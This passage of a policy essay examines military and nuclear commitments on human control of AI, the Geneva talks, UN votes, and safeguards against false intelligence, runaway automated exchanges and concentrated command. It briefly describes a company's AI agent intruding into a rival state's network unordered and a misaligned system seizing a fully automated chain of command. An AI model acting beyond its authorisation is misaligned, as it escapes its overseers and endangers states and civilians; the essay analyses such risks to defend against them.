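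On nuclear weapons, Russia told the 2026 treaty review that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" and that its highest leaders exercise strict oversight. Perimeter could fit that description, at least in the accounts where officers in a bunker make the final choice.

China's language is broader in places. In its arms-control white paper of November 2025, the Chinese government called it essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons, and unauthorized action is the right danger to address. But China can decide which systems are "relevant", and the sentence doesn't commit it to any particular step.

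China has been more precise about which weapons it considers unacceptable, but its definition covers very few. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five basic features of lethal autonomous weapons, including the absence of human control throughout a mission and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. Hardly any armed force would want to buy a weapon like that. A weapon with an off switch falls outside the definition, even if nobody would know when to use the switch.

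### Rules for conventional weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate". A Pentagon official told CNN that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text does not require that. It allows weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input, provided they have first been tested and, in many cases, reviewed by senior officials. This is control through limits set in advance, and it can be a serious form of control if the limits are good.

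The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover an agent defending a naval base's network or a chatbot that writes intelligence reports.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, so its 2023 wording may not last. The Senate committee's bill would put firmer requirements into law. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. These requirements come closer to informed refusal than anything in the directive. The committee assigned performance checks to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

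The United States also led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states have endorsed, though not Russia or China. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons. The endorsing states agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, and that they should be able to deactivate systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration comes closer than other international texts to addressing the officer's problem, but it is not legally binding, and training would not add a radar track to her screen. An early draft from February 2023 repeated the 2022 promise about nuclear weapons, but the final version that November left it out.

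States are not close to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The obvious forum for one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. When the parties met in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the majority began the week by proposing to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two on Saturday morning, during the last night of talks, it had weakened this to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later both were gone from the text. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus,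 an instrument", and left open whether it would be legally binding.

Løvold, who wants a treaty, calls this a failure, but it goes slightly further than the previous mandate, from 2023, under which experts had only to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Those elements now exist, and more than 70 states had accepted them as a basis for negotiations by September, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Any one party can still block the result. A treaty would cover weapons, but probably not software that recommends where to aim them.

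### The widest promise and who refused it

The UN General Assembly has gone furthest on nuclear command. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. They expressed concern about hallucinations, misleading outputs and shorter decision times. They also urged nuclear states to publish policies that put the principle into practice, and put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

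The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly voting record. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either abstained or voted against it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so this one does not bind states even though it uses the word "demands".

The United States voted against the resolution, although its own policy supports human control. Its objections appear to concern the United Nations more than nuclear weapons. It also voted against a general resolution on military AI, as did Russia. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. In the debate, the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S.,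 Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The same split appeared on 4 December 2026, when a conference of the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, as reported in 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

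Britain is trying a different forum, the G20. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that countries agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the G20, which makes it a better starting point than a conference with none of them. But the proposal concerns AI in general, and governments often exempt their armed forces from general rules on technology. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

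### What the promises leave out

In early warning, the word "informing" may mean little in practice. The US military already uses semi-automated systems to detect and track possible launches, and it wants to automate more of this work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by judging an object's speed, shape and altitude. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

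A good filter of this kind would have shortened several of NORAD's false alarms. But suppose it discards a thousand false tracks a day before any officer sees them. If each deletion is an action critical to informing the President, a person has to approve all thousand, and the filter saves no work. But software may decide what counts as a warning without breaking the promise if none of the deletions is critical. The sensible answer lies somewhere between, perhaps with people checking a sample and setting the rules for the rest, but no government has published such an answer.

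The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Scharre and Depp find that the Pentagon gives nuclear AI a low priority. The two accounts are compatible because a command can use AI heavily for analysis while keeping it away from launch systems, although that analysis still informs decisions.

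Laws and promises cover less outside nuclear command. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. A conventional strike on a satellite that also warns of nuclear attack could frighten a rival into nuclear escalation without breaking any promise about nuclear launch. When American forces nearly boarded the Chinese ship in 2026, a chatbot supplied the false intelligence but officers made the decisions, so everyone could have kept every promise in the table.

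Current commitments cover private systems least. None requires a government to prevent a company's agent from entering a rival's military network, or to tell the rival if it does. Incident disclosure under the Manchester Compact might eventually help, and the next step would be a dedicated agreement between rivals. Companies sometimes set their own limits, but these last only as long as the customer accepts them. When Anthropic refused to remove contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. Hegseth had already told his department in January to require vendors to accept "any lawful use".

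### The case for a narrow promise

Defenders of the existing promises can reply that rivals will accept only narrow ones. A promise that no machine will decide to launch is easy to understand. It does not require governments to reveal their software or agree on what "meaningful" means, and most of them would give up nothing they want. Biden and Xi could agree to it at a single meeting, whereas the parties in Geneva spent a night removing the word "negotiate". Scharre and Depp call the agreement with China "a valuable first step".

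I think this reply would be stronger if the next steps had followed.

According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

The narrow promise has some value. A leader tempted to threaten an automatic nuclear response, as in Schwartz and Horowitz's story about Estonia, would first have to break a public commitment, and officers and allies could hold that against him. But the promise is no easier to verify than a wide one, since outsiders can't see what a launch system's software does. It was also easy to make, partly because few governments wanted to give a machine that decision. And it would have changed little in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, when no machine had the power to launch and the danger came from false warnings from machines.

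The argument about rivals applies only to agreements with them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends self-imposed limits because international restrictions on AI are hard to verify. The United States could define which actions it considers critical to informing a president and require independent evidence at each of them, without any agreement with Russia or China. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient", and a government that agrees can start with its own forces. The Senate committee needed only domestic votes for its requirements on monitoring data and targeting records.

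## Safeguards beyond a human approver

A human approver is not enough when the information behind a decision is wrong. NTI (2025), a US nuclear security organisation, also heard this concern in interviews with 32 experts. Other safeguards work before the approver sees anything or after the order has gone out. Each takes time or money or reduces secrecy, and each blocks only some of the four routes by which an AI system becomes an unintended actor: false premises, narrowed options, automatic responses and acts that nobody ordered.

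### Tracing a claim to its source

The most direct protection against a false premise is to require that every important claim in an intelligence report link to the raw material behind it, and that any text a model wrote be marked. An officer who reads "nuclear weapons components" could then check the cargo list for them.

A useful mark would show which sentences a model copied from a document and which it inferred by combining several, since a false connection between true statements is hard to spot. A single mark on the whole report would do much less, because once most staff draft with AI, nearly every report will carry it and readers will stop noticing it.

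American agencies already have parts of such a system. A US intelligence directive has required analysts to cite their sources in finished analysis since 2007. The Pentagon adopted "traceability" as one of five ethical principles for AI in 2020, but according to the summary in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, it mainly means training staff to understand their tools. An investigator may find that nobody was required to keep an analyst's chatbot prompts. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, describes new guidance on when agencies should preserve AI-related material.

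Tracing claims to their sources also conflicts with secrecy. Agencies restrict access to intercepts because a leak would show a rival which of its communications they can read, so the officer who most needs to check an intercept may not be allowed to. A cleared colleague could check it instead, but that takes longer. Links to sources also don't help if nobody opens them, because language models sometimes cite a real document that doesn't support the claim, and the citation may make a busy reader trust the claim more.

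### A second source with different weaknesses

Nuclear warning relies on two kinds of sensor because they are unlikely to fail together. Intelligence staff could apply the same rule to AI, but independence would be harder to judge because reports from two commands may come from the same model. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this "algorithmic monoculture" and argues that it removes the variety of thinking that lets people notice what a shared model misses.

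Intelligence reports can seem to corroborate each other when they rely on the same source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger traced back to the same forged documents. To catch this with AI-assisted reports, an officer would need to know which model and which documents each report used. Reports based on different documents can still share an error if the same model read them all and tends to mistake ordinary industrial equipment for weapons.

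The Pentagon offers its staff models from more than one company, but this helps only a little because those models were trained on much of the same public text. The main drawback of requiring a second source is delay. The rule also doesn't cover cases where only one source exists, as often happens with a secret weapons programme, and a commander who wants to act may keep asking until somebody agrees.

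### Testing people with planted errors

Staff who are supposed to catch a model's mistakes get little practice if the mistakes are rare. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, volunteers who searched images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this problem by using software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards.

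An intelligence office could do the same with AI summaries. Suppose it handles 2,000 a month and adds 40 that contain deliberate errors, and its staff catch 30 of them. Their detection rate is about 75%, give or take 13 percentage points. A commander can use that rate to decide how much to trust the office, and to find the workload at which the rate drops sharply. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Stanislav Petrov had one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it, whereas someone who approves a thousand targets in a day is not really reviewing them.

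Training has helped in experiments, but only with some errors. After an experiment in which students followed a faulty computer aid, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias. Those people followed bad advice less often, but they still missed just as many problems that the aid failed to report. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, which suggests that requiring another signature may not fix a weak check.

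The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends training operators and setting purchasing standards for reliability and ease of monitoring. Planted errors would give both the training and the standards a measurable target, but they also create a serious danger of false alarms. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 happened because a simulated attack reached the live display, and a planted report about a Chinese ship could cause one in the same way. The office would have to withdraw every planted error before the report left the building. It would also need new errors for each new model, or its staff would learn to recognise the tests instead of the model's mistakes.

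### Asking whether to act at all

Tracing and second sources do not help when a list of options is accurate but too short. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a partial remedy in British targeting practice. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a separate policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike may still divide an alliance or anger a country whose support is needed for an eventual settlement.

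Summers thinks Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree now which judgements humans must still make. "Should we?" is a good candidate, because it can't be answered with a fixed rule. The adviser would need the authority to add options, including diplomatic ones, and enough time to think of them. An adviser who sees only the software's list and has a minute per target would add little.

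### Halts between automated systems

In the earlier example, where each round multiplied the force of an exchange by 1.8, two automated navies could raise it 19-fold in 50 seconds. If each system could reply only twice before a person had to approve more, the exchange would stop after 20 seconds, at about three times its original force.

A cap may work even if only one side has it. If the rival's system also fires only when fired upon, it will return the capped system's last shot and then stop, so the navy with the cap leaves one attack unanswered. But if the rival is attacking on purpose, the navy could lose its ship because of the cap. A sensible rule would therefore let the system shoot down incoming missiles without limit and cap only its fire at the ship or base that launched them.

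The Belfer Center describes systems that pause an attack when they detect civilians or the symbols used on humanitarian sites. Such a pause depends on the software recognising these correctly, so it may fail in the same cases where the targeting software fails. A limit on the number of shots doesn't depend on recognition, but an enemy who knows the limit can use it up with decoys and then attack. Keeping the limit secret prevents this, but then it can't reassure the enemy.

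### Keeping AI out of parts of nuclear command

A government could also ban AI from some nuclear systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) finds that AI is already used in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing, so it is too late to ban it from all of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers AI useful for planning and for predicting when equipment will need repair.

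The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control, the President's exercise of authority. US doctrine divides command and control into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. A state could decide where to allow AI function by function, for example by permitting it in planning but excluding it from the equipment that authenticates and carries launch orders.

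Situation monitoring is harder, because that is where AI is most useful and where false alarms begin. One compromise would be to keep machine learning out of one of the two sensor paths that a warning requires, so that a flaw in learned software could not produce false signals on both. The path without machine learning would be cruder and may miss things or report them later, and officers might come to ignore it. A contractor's update could also end the separation without anyone deciding to, by adding a model to the software that filters data for the supposedly AI-free display.

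No such line would stop a false report that reaches the President through an ordinary intelligence briefing.

### Torges's three kinds of safeguard

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how automation removes people who can resist an order. An order to take an island passes down through officers who break it into smaller orders. Each of them can question it, carry it out slowly or, if it is plainly unlawful, refuse. A drone that follows a piloted aircraft does none of this. A lead drone may soon turn an order to suppress a sector's air defences into instructions for a whole swarm, which would remove another layer of people. If machines replaced every layer, a hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned system would only need to gain control at the top.

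Nuclear forces have long put overwhelming power in a few hands, and Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from them:

- Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic codes and on protecting the systems that carry orders.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one point of control can reach, and avoids a single flaw that every part shares.
- Soundness of command checks whether an order should be obeyed. It requires more than one party to commit the force, or lets those below refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

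Torges argues that commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control from enemies and faulty machines. Commanders often resist soundness because it constrains them, and they usually have to agree before anyone can introduce it. American nuclear practice fits this pattern well. Officers work in pairs to launch a missile, but the President can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

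The argument is strongest if "commander" means the person at the top, because a lock that protects a president's control takes some away from the officers below. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years set the codes on its missiles' locks to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Pete Hegseth's description of testing as a possible "blocker" suggests that leaders may also trade their own control for speed.

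Containment protects better against a coup than against escalation, unless each separately controlled part of the force is also too weak to do much harm. Suppose one hub controls a thousand drones and has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. Dividing the drones among ten hubs, each with the same 1% chance and unrelated flaws, makes it almost impossible to lose control of all of them at once. (If all ten hubs run the same software, a shared flaw could bring the danger back.) But the chance that at least one hub fails rises to nearly 10%, and a hundred drones firing on a rival's fleet are enough to start a crisis.

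Torges is mostly concerned with orders passed down the chain of command, but false premises reach commanders from below. The preparations to board the Chinese ship apparently followed real orders from people entitled to give them, so the orders would have passed every authentication check. Soundness of command would have helped only if the second party had its own information about the cargo.

### Hotlines and an agreement on incidents

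Some safeguards need a rival's cooperation. Horowitz discusses confidence-building measures, which usually involve sharing information, allowing inspections, setting rules for how forces behave near each other, or limiting military readiness.

A hotline is the simplest safeguard. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Their hotline carries text rather than speech, which is useful now that software can clone voices. A message can correct a false premise or stop an exchange between automated systems. A hotline is inexpensive, but a government using it may have to reveal what its sensors detected.

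A hotline doesn't help if the other side won't answer, as when China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023 after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline also doesn't help if the caller doesn't know what happened. In 2026, for example, the American government would not have known for weeks that a company's AI agent was behind an intrusion. Automated cyber defences must not be able to block the line.

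Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's vessels, requires them to signal certain manoeuvres, and has the two navies meet regularly to discuss incidents. Horowitz judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

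The new agreement would encourage states to share information about AI-enabled systems, especially those deployed in the field. A navy might notify a rival that it is testing uncrewed boats in a certain area, and later explain why one of them turned towards a frigate. This matters because it is hard to convince anyone that a software error was an accident. Outsiders can see a bent rudder, but not how much autonomy a boat had when it turned. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, when states have less reason to lie about how autonomous their systems are.

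Sharing safeguards with a rival would mean giving up some secrecy. A rival that knows an uncrewed boat never fires first can harass it safely, and details about how one side makes its AI reliable could help the other build better weapons. Horowitz suggests that the easiest things to share would be modern equivalents of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, because they make weapons safer without making them more effective. He adds that nobody yet knows how this would work for AI.

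### Telling a rival about a stray agent

A disclosure rule could require a private company whose AI agent enters a rival state's network to tell its own government within hours, and require that government to pass the records to the affected state. The rule could prevent retaliation based on a mistaken belief about who ordered the intrusion, though it would not prevent the intrusion itself.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a Cold War precedent. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. This puts the duty on the victim, which is useful because the victim may notice first. A modern version could require the victim to ask the other government before retaliating, and require that government to check with its companies.

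Companies would dislike handing over records that expose their methods, and the victim would have to admit that its network had a security flaw. A government could also abuse the arrangement by blaming its own spying on a company. But the biggest weakness is late detection, as in the Medicare case. Disclosure therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents while they run and keep them off networks they have no reason to enter.

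### Checking a promise about software

States can verify some arms limits by measuring the weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from the outside. As Fujimoto and Benz explain, inspectors told them apart with equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads. Trained people on both sides could check the result against an objective standard.

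An inspector who received a complete copy of a targeting model would have billions of numbers and no readable rule for when it recommends firing. Interpretability researchers try to break such models into understandable parts, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that their methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that rules written for conventional autonomous weapons do not fit opaque modern AI. Even a perfect inspection would cover only the software installed that day, and a navy could load a different version after the inspectors left.

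Cryptography could help after an incident. In advance, a state could give its rival a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that would not match if anyone altered the program. The state could later prove which program it had declared, but not that the boat involved was running it.

Physical limits are easier to check. Inspectors can see whether warheads are stored apart from their launchers, or whether the switches on a launch console are too far apart for one person to turn at the same time. These limits slow down a launch whatever the software recommends.

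Current politics do not favor international agreements. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The Irregular Warfare Center says that China is building military AI while declining to define its limits, and that the US-led political declaration on military AI seems to get little attention in Washington. Safeguards that states adopt for their own protection, such as tracing and independent sources, are more realistic for now.

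### Which safeguard blocks which route

The entries are rough judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Safeguard | False premises | Narrowed options | Automatic responses | Unordered acts | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing to raw sources | Yes | No | No | No | Nobody opens the links |
| Independent second source | Yes | No | Partly | No | Both sources share a hidden origin |
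| Planted errors | Partly | Partly | No | No | Staff learn to spot the tests |
| Separate policy adviser | No | Yes | No | No | The adviser sees only the software's list |
| Caps and halts | No | No | Yes | No | An enemy uses up the cap |
| AI-free parts of NC3 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | An update brings AI back in |
| Integrity of command | No | No | No | Partly | The order is genuine but mistaken |
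| Containment | No | No | Partly | Partly | Every part shares one flaw |
| Soundness of command | Partly | Partly | No | No | The commander won't accept it |
| Hotline | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Nobody answers |
| Incidents agreement | No | No | Partly | Partly | States stop sharing in a crisis |
| Quick disclosure | No | No | No | Partly | The company hasn't noticed |

No safeguard in the table fully blocks acts that no one ordered. A government can limit the damage from a private AI agent, but only the company running the agent is well placed to stop it.

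### The Chinese ship again

Tracing claims to their sources would have caught the error about the cargo earliest. The analyst would have had to attach a source to the claim about nuclear components before sending the report, and could have corrected the claim then if neither the manifest nor the intercepts supported it. But this safeguard relies on the same analyst who had already trusted the chatbot twice, so it would be safer to require the office that circulates reports to read the sources as well.

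Requiring an independent source would have taken effect slightly later, after the report arrived but before the aircraft took off. It is the stronger protection because it would also have caught a forged manifest or a misleading intercept. Officials did eventually look at the intelligence more closely, and this requirement would have made them do it sooner. Practice with planted errors might have made the analyst more suspicious, though nobody can know.

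Most of the other measures would not have helped, because no automated weapons were exchanging fire, the episode did not involve nuclear command, and nobody had forged an order. But a call to Beijing could have worked even at a late stage, by starting the kind of negotiation that led to an inspection of the *Yinhe* in 1993.

### When there is no time to check

Checks take time, and commanders can rightly object that for some decisions the delay can lose a war. A ship with a missile 30 seconds away can't wait for a second source, and an army that takes a day to confirm every target will find that many have moved.

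Checks should be stricter for actions that people can't undo. Following a ship, moving a frigate closer or putting a crew on standby can be reversed within hours, so one unconfirmed report may be enough to justify them. Boarding a ship by force or sinking it can't be reversed, and should require confirmation from an independent source. Shooting down a missile is also irreversible, but it kills nobody if the object really is a missile. A system could therefore fire automatically at an object flying just above the sea at twice the speed of sound, but let a person decide whether to fire at slower, higher objects, since one of them might be an airliner.

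Some military steps look reversible only to the side taking them. When American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980, they could switch them off again, but Soviet officers could not know that they would. A military that orders such a step also needs to call or notify its rival at the same time.

The time available for a decision also varies widely. The Arms Control Association notes that a leader deciding on nuclear use may have only minutes under a policy of launching on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. American forces had time in the case of the Chinese ship. A cargo ship covers roughly 300 nautical miles a day, so they could have followed it while someone checked the manifest. If it had been an hour from an Iranian port, the choice would have been harder, and commanders might reasonably have accepted more risk of a mistake.

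AI can also offset some of the delay. If a chatbot reduces a day of reading to ten minutes, using it still saves the commander most of a day, even with a two-hour check. Summers similarly argues that the technology that speeds up targeting should also improve oversight.

No checking procedure can create much time for a decision to launch nuclear weapons on warning, so safety depends on planning to wait and having forces that would survive an attack.

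## Who should decide on escalation

Nuclear weapons must work whenever a legitimate authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. The "always" requirement comes from deterrence, according to War on the Rocks, since a rival must expect retaliation even after a surprise attack. A government that gives a submarine's officers everything they need to fire makes retaliation more reliable, but it also makes an unauthorized launch easier. If it instead locks the missiles with a code that only the president knows, the officers can't retaliate if the president dies before sharing it.

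Changing the number of people who decide involves the same trade. Suppose a leader would wrongly order a launch in 2% of serious false alarms, and would be dead, out of reach or unwilling to act in 10% of real attacks. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Who can order a launch | Wrong launch after a false alarm | No launch after a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 2% | 10% |
| Two leaders, who must agree | 0.04% | 19% |
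| Either of two leaders | 4% | 1% |

The figures in the table apply only if the two leaders make their mistakes independently. If both hear the same briefing, and each makes half of the other's mistakes, then requiring them to agree lowers the rate of wrong launches only to 1%.

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons even more closely than other weapons. A paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) warns that some states may loosen or tighten control as a conflict unfolds. If they loosen it, more people can order a launch just when a false report would alarm them most.

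### The argument for leaving it to people

Many people think that only human beings should decide on escalation. The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever decides should have to answer for the result.
2. Whoever decides should grasp what is at stake.
3. Whoever decides should be able to doubt the evidence.
4. Only people can do all three.

The first premise is why Erskine and Miller worry about leaders who credit AI with agency. They write about the decision to go to war, which a democratic government has to justify in public, and a minister can't do that by pointing to a model's output. One objection is that accountability is weakest where it matters most, because a leader who starts a nuclear war may not live to face a court, and a dictator might never have faced one. Another is that people can answer for a decision they made in advance, such as switching on a missile defence system.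 So the premise shows that every decision needs a responsible person, but not that this person has to approve each shot.

The second premise has some historical support. A study of American presidents and nuclear weapons, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that presidents were horrified by plans for total nuclear war and looked for smaller options. They made nuclear threats but tried to avoid carrying them out. Language models can write movingly about the dead, but in Touchent's experiment Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought up the moral consequences of a launch mainly when it reasoned in Japanese. Concern that depends so much on the language isn't a reliable grasp of the stakes. But people who grasp the stakes can still choose badly. A leader who vividly imagines losing a city may be more willing to strike first.

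People have a mixed record of questioning apparent attacks. Petrov doubted his satellites' warning, but the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriots were too quick to believe they were under attack. Stress makes people see what they expect to see. Software doesn't get frightened, and it could in principle allow for most alarms being false, but it has no real nuclear attacks to learn from. A person who has 30 seconds and one summary to judge an alarm is hardly more able to question it than the software is.

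I find the argument convincing for decisions that can wait for hours. When a decision must be made within seconds, an officer may satisfy the first premise but neither of the next two. In that case, it is better for an accountable person to set the limits beforehand.

### One political leader

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* finds this arrangement precarious because presidents may make concessions to military expertise, though it notes that some might call it maximum civilian control. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), the rule that two people must act together is common throughout the chain of command, yet several nuclear-armed states concentrate the legal authority to order nuclear use at the top.

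Sole authority is fast, makes it clear who is responsible, and prevents a general from lawfully starting a nuclear war against the president's wishes. Its weakness is that it depends on one person's judgement at the time. In August 1974, during the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check any unusual orders with him first. This safeguard was improvised, and he had no clear legal power to block an order from the president.

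AI adds a different weakness. A false report has to convince only one person, who may have no time to ask where it came from.

The usual defence of sole authority, that missiles could arrive within minutes, is a much stronger reason to let one person order retaliation than to let one person start a nuclear war. A president who is thinking of using nuclear weapons first has usually had days to consider it.

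### Several leaders or a legislature

Several proposals would add a second decision-maker only for the first use of nuclear weapons. In 2016, members of Congress Ted Lieu and Edward Markey introduced a bill, which has not passed, to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In 2018, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that the defense secretary should certify that a first-use order is genuine and the attorney general that it is legal. This would be quicker and easier to keep secret than seeking approval from Congress, but the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them.

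Critics reply that the threat of first use protects American allies against a conventional invasion, and that a rival might not believe a threat that takes a vote to carry out. This is a real drawback of requiring a vote, but European allies may not want their safety to depend on one person's mood either.

Legislatures can slow a government down when there is time. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against the principle of military action in Syria, where the government had used chemical weapons. President Obama then asked Congress to authorise American strikes. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove the weapons. (Some critics think the episode damaged American credibility.)

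Requiring more people to approve escalation does not help if they all rely on the same bad information. In October 2002 both houses of Congress authorised war against Iraq by large majorities, after intelligence agencies had wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A second decision-maker helps most if that person has separate advisers and can see the raw evidence.

### Commanders with authority in advance

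From the Eisenhower to the Ford administration, up to seven senior American commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The instructions that followed Eisenhower's authorisation of May 1957 applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president (quoted in Feaver and Geers). Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and wanted all the commanders to understand them the same way. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remain.

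Pre-delegation has some advantages over the alternatives. If an attack kills the president, authority passes to the vice-president, then to the Speaker of the House and down a list of officials, few of whom know the war plans. If some of them lost contact and then regained it, the country could have several people who each believe they are president. Pre-delegation avoids this confusion and costs almost nothing. It also keeps the decision legally with the president, who can set narrow conditions and take back control once communications return.

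The main danger of pre-delegation is that a commander who can launch when nobody is left to confirm the order can also launch without permission, and everyone below him will think the order is genuine. Requiring a code from Washington would prevent this, but he then couldn't launch if nobody there survived to send it. Pre-delegation therefore depends on the commander's integrity and on his judgment of whether the conditions for launch have been met. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He might have regarded this as defence even if the president thought it would start a nuclear war.

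Advance orders can also become outdated. Feaver and Geers describe a plan called Furtherance, which provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and limiting the response to a conventional attack to conventional weapons. By then China and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals. Under the older instructions, the United States might have destroyed a country that had not attacked it.

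The case for pre-delegation is stronger for defensive weapons. In the 1950s the United States deployed nuclear-armed air-defence missiles, which had only a short time to hit an incoming bomber. An unauthorised launch would have been terrible, but the warheads would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, so the Soviet Union would have had less reason to retaliate. Eisenhower still worried about the implications for allies, whose territory was at risk from a decision they did not control.

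### Companies that supply the models

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a law on industrial production to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

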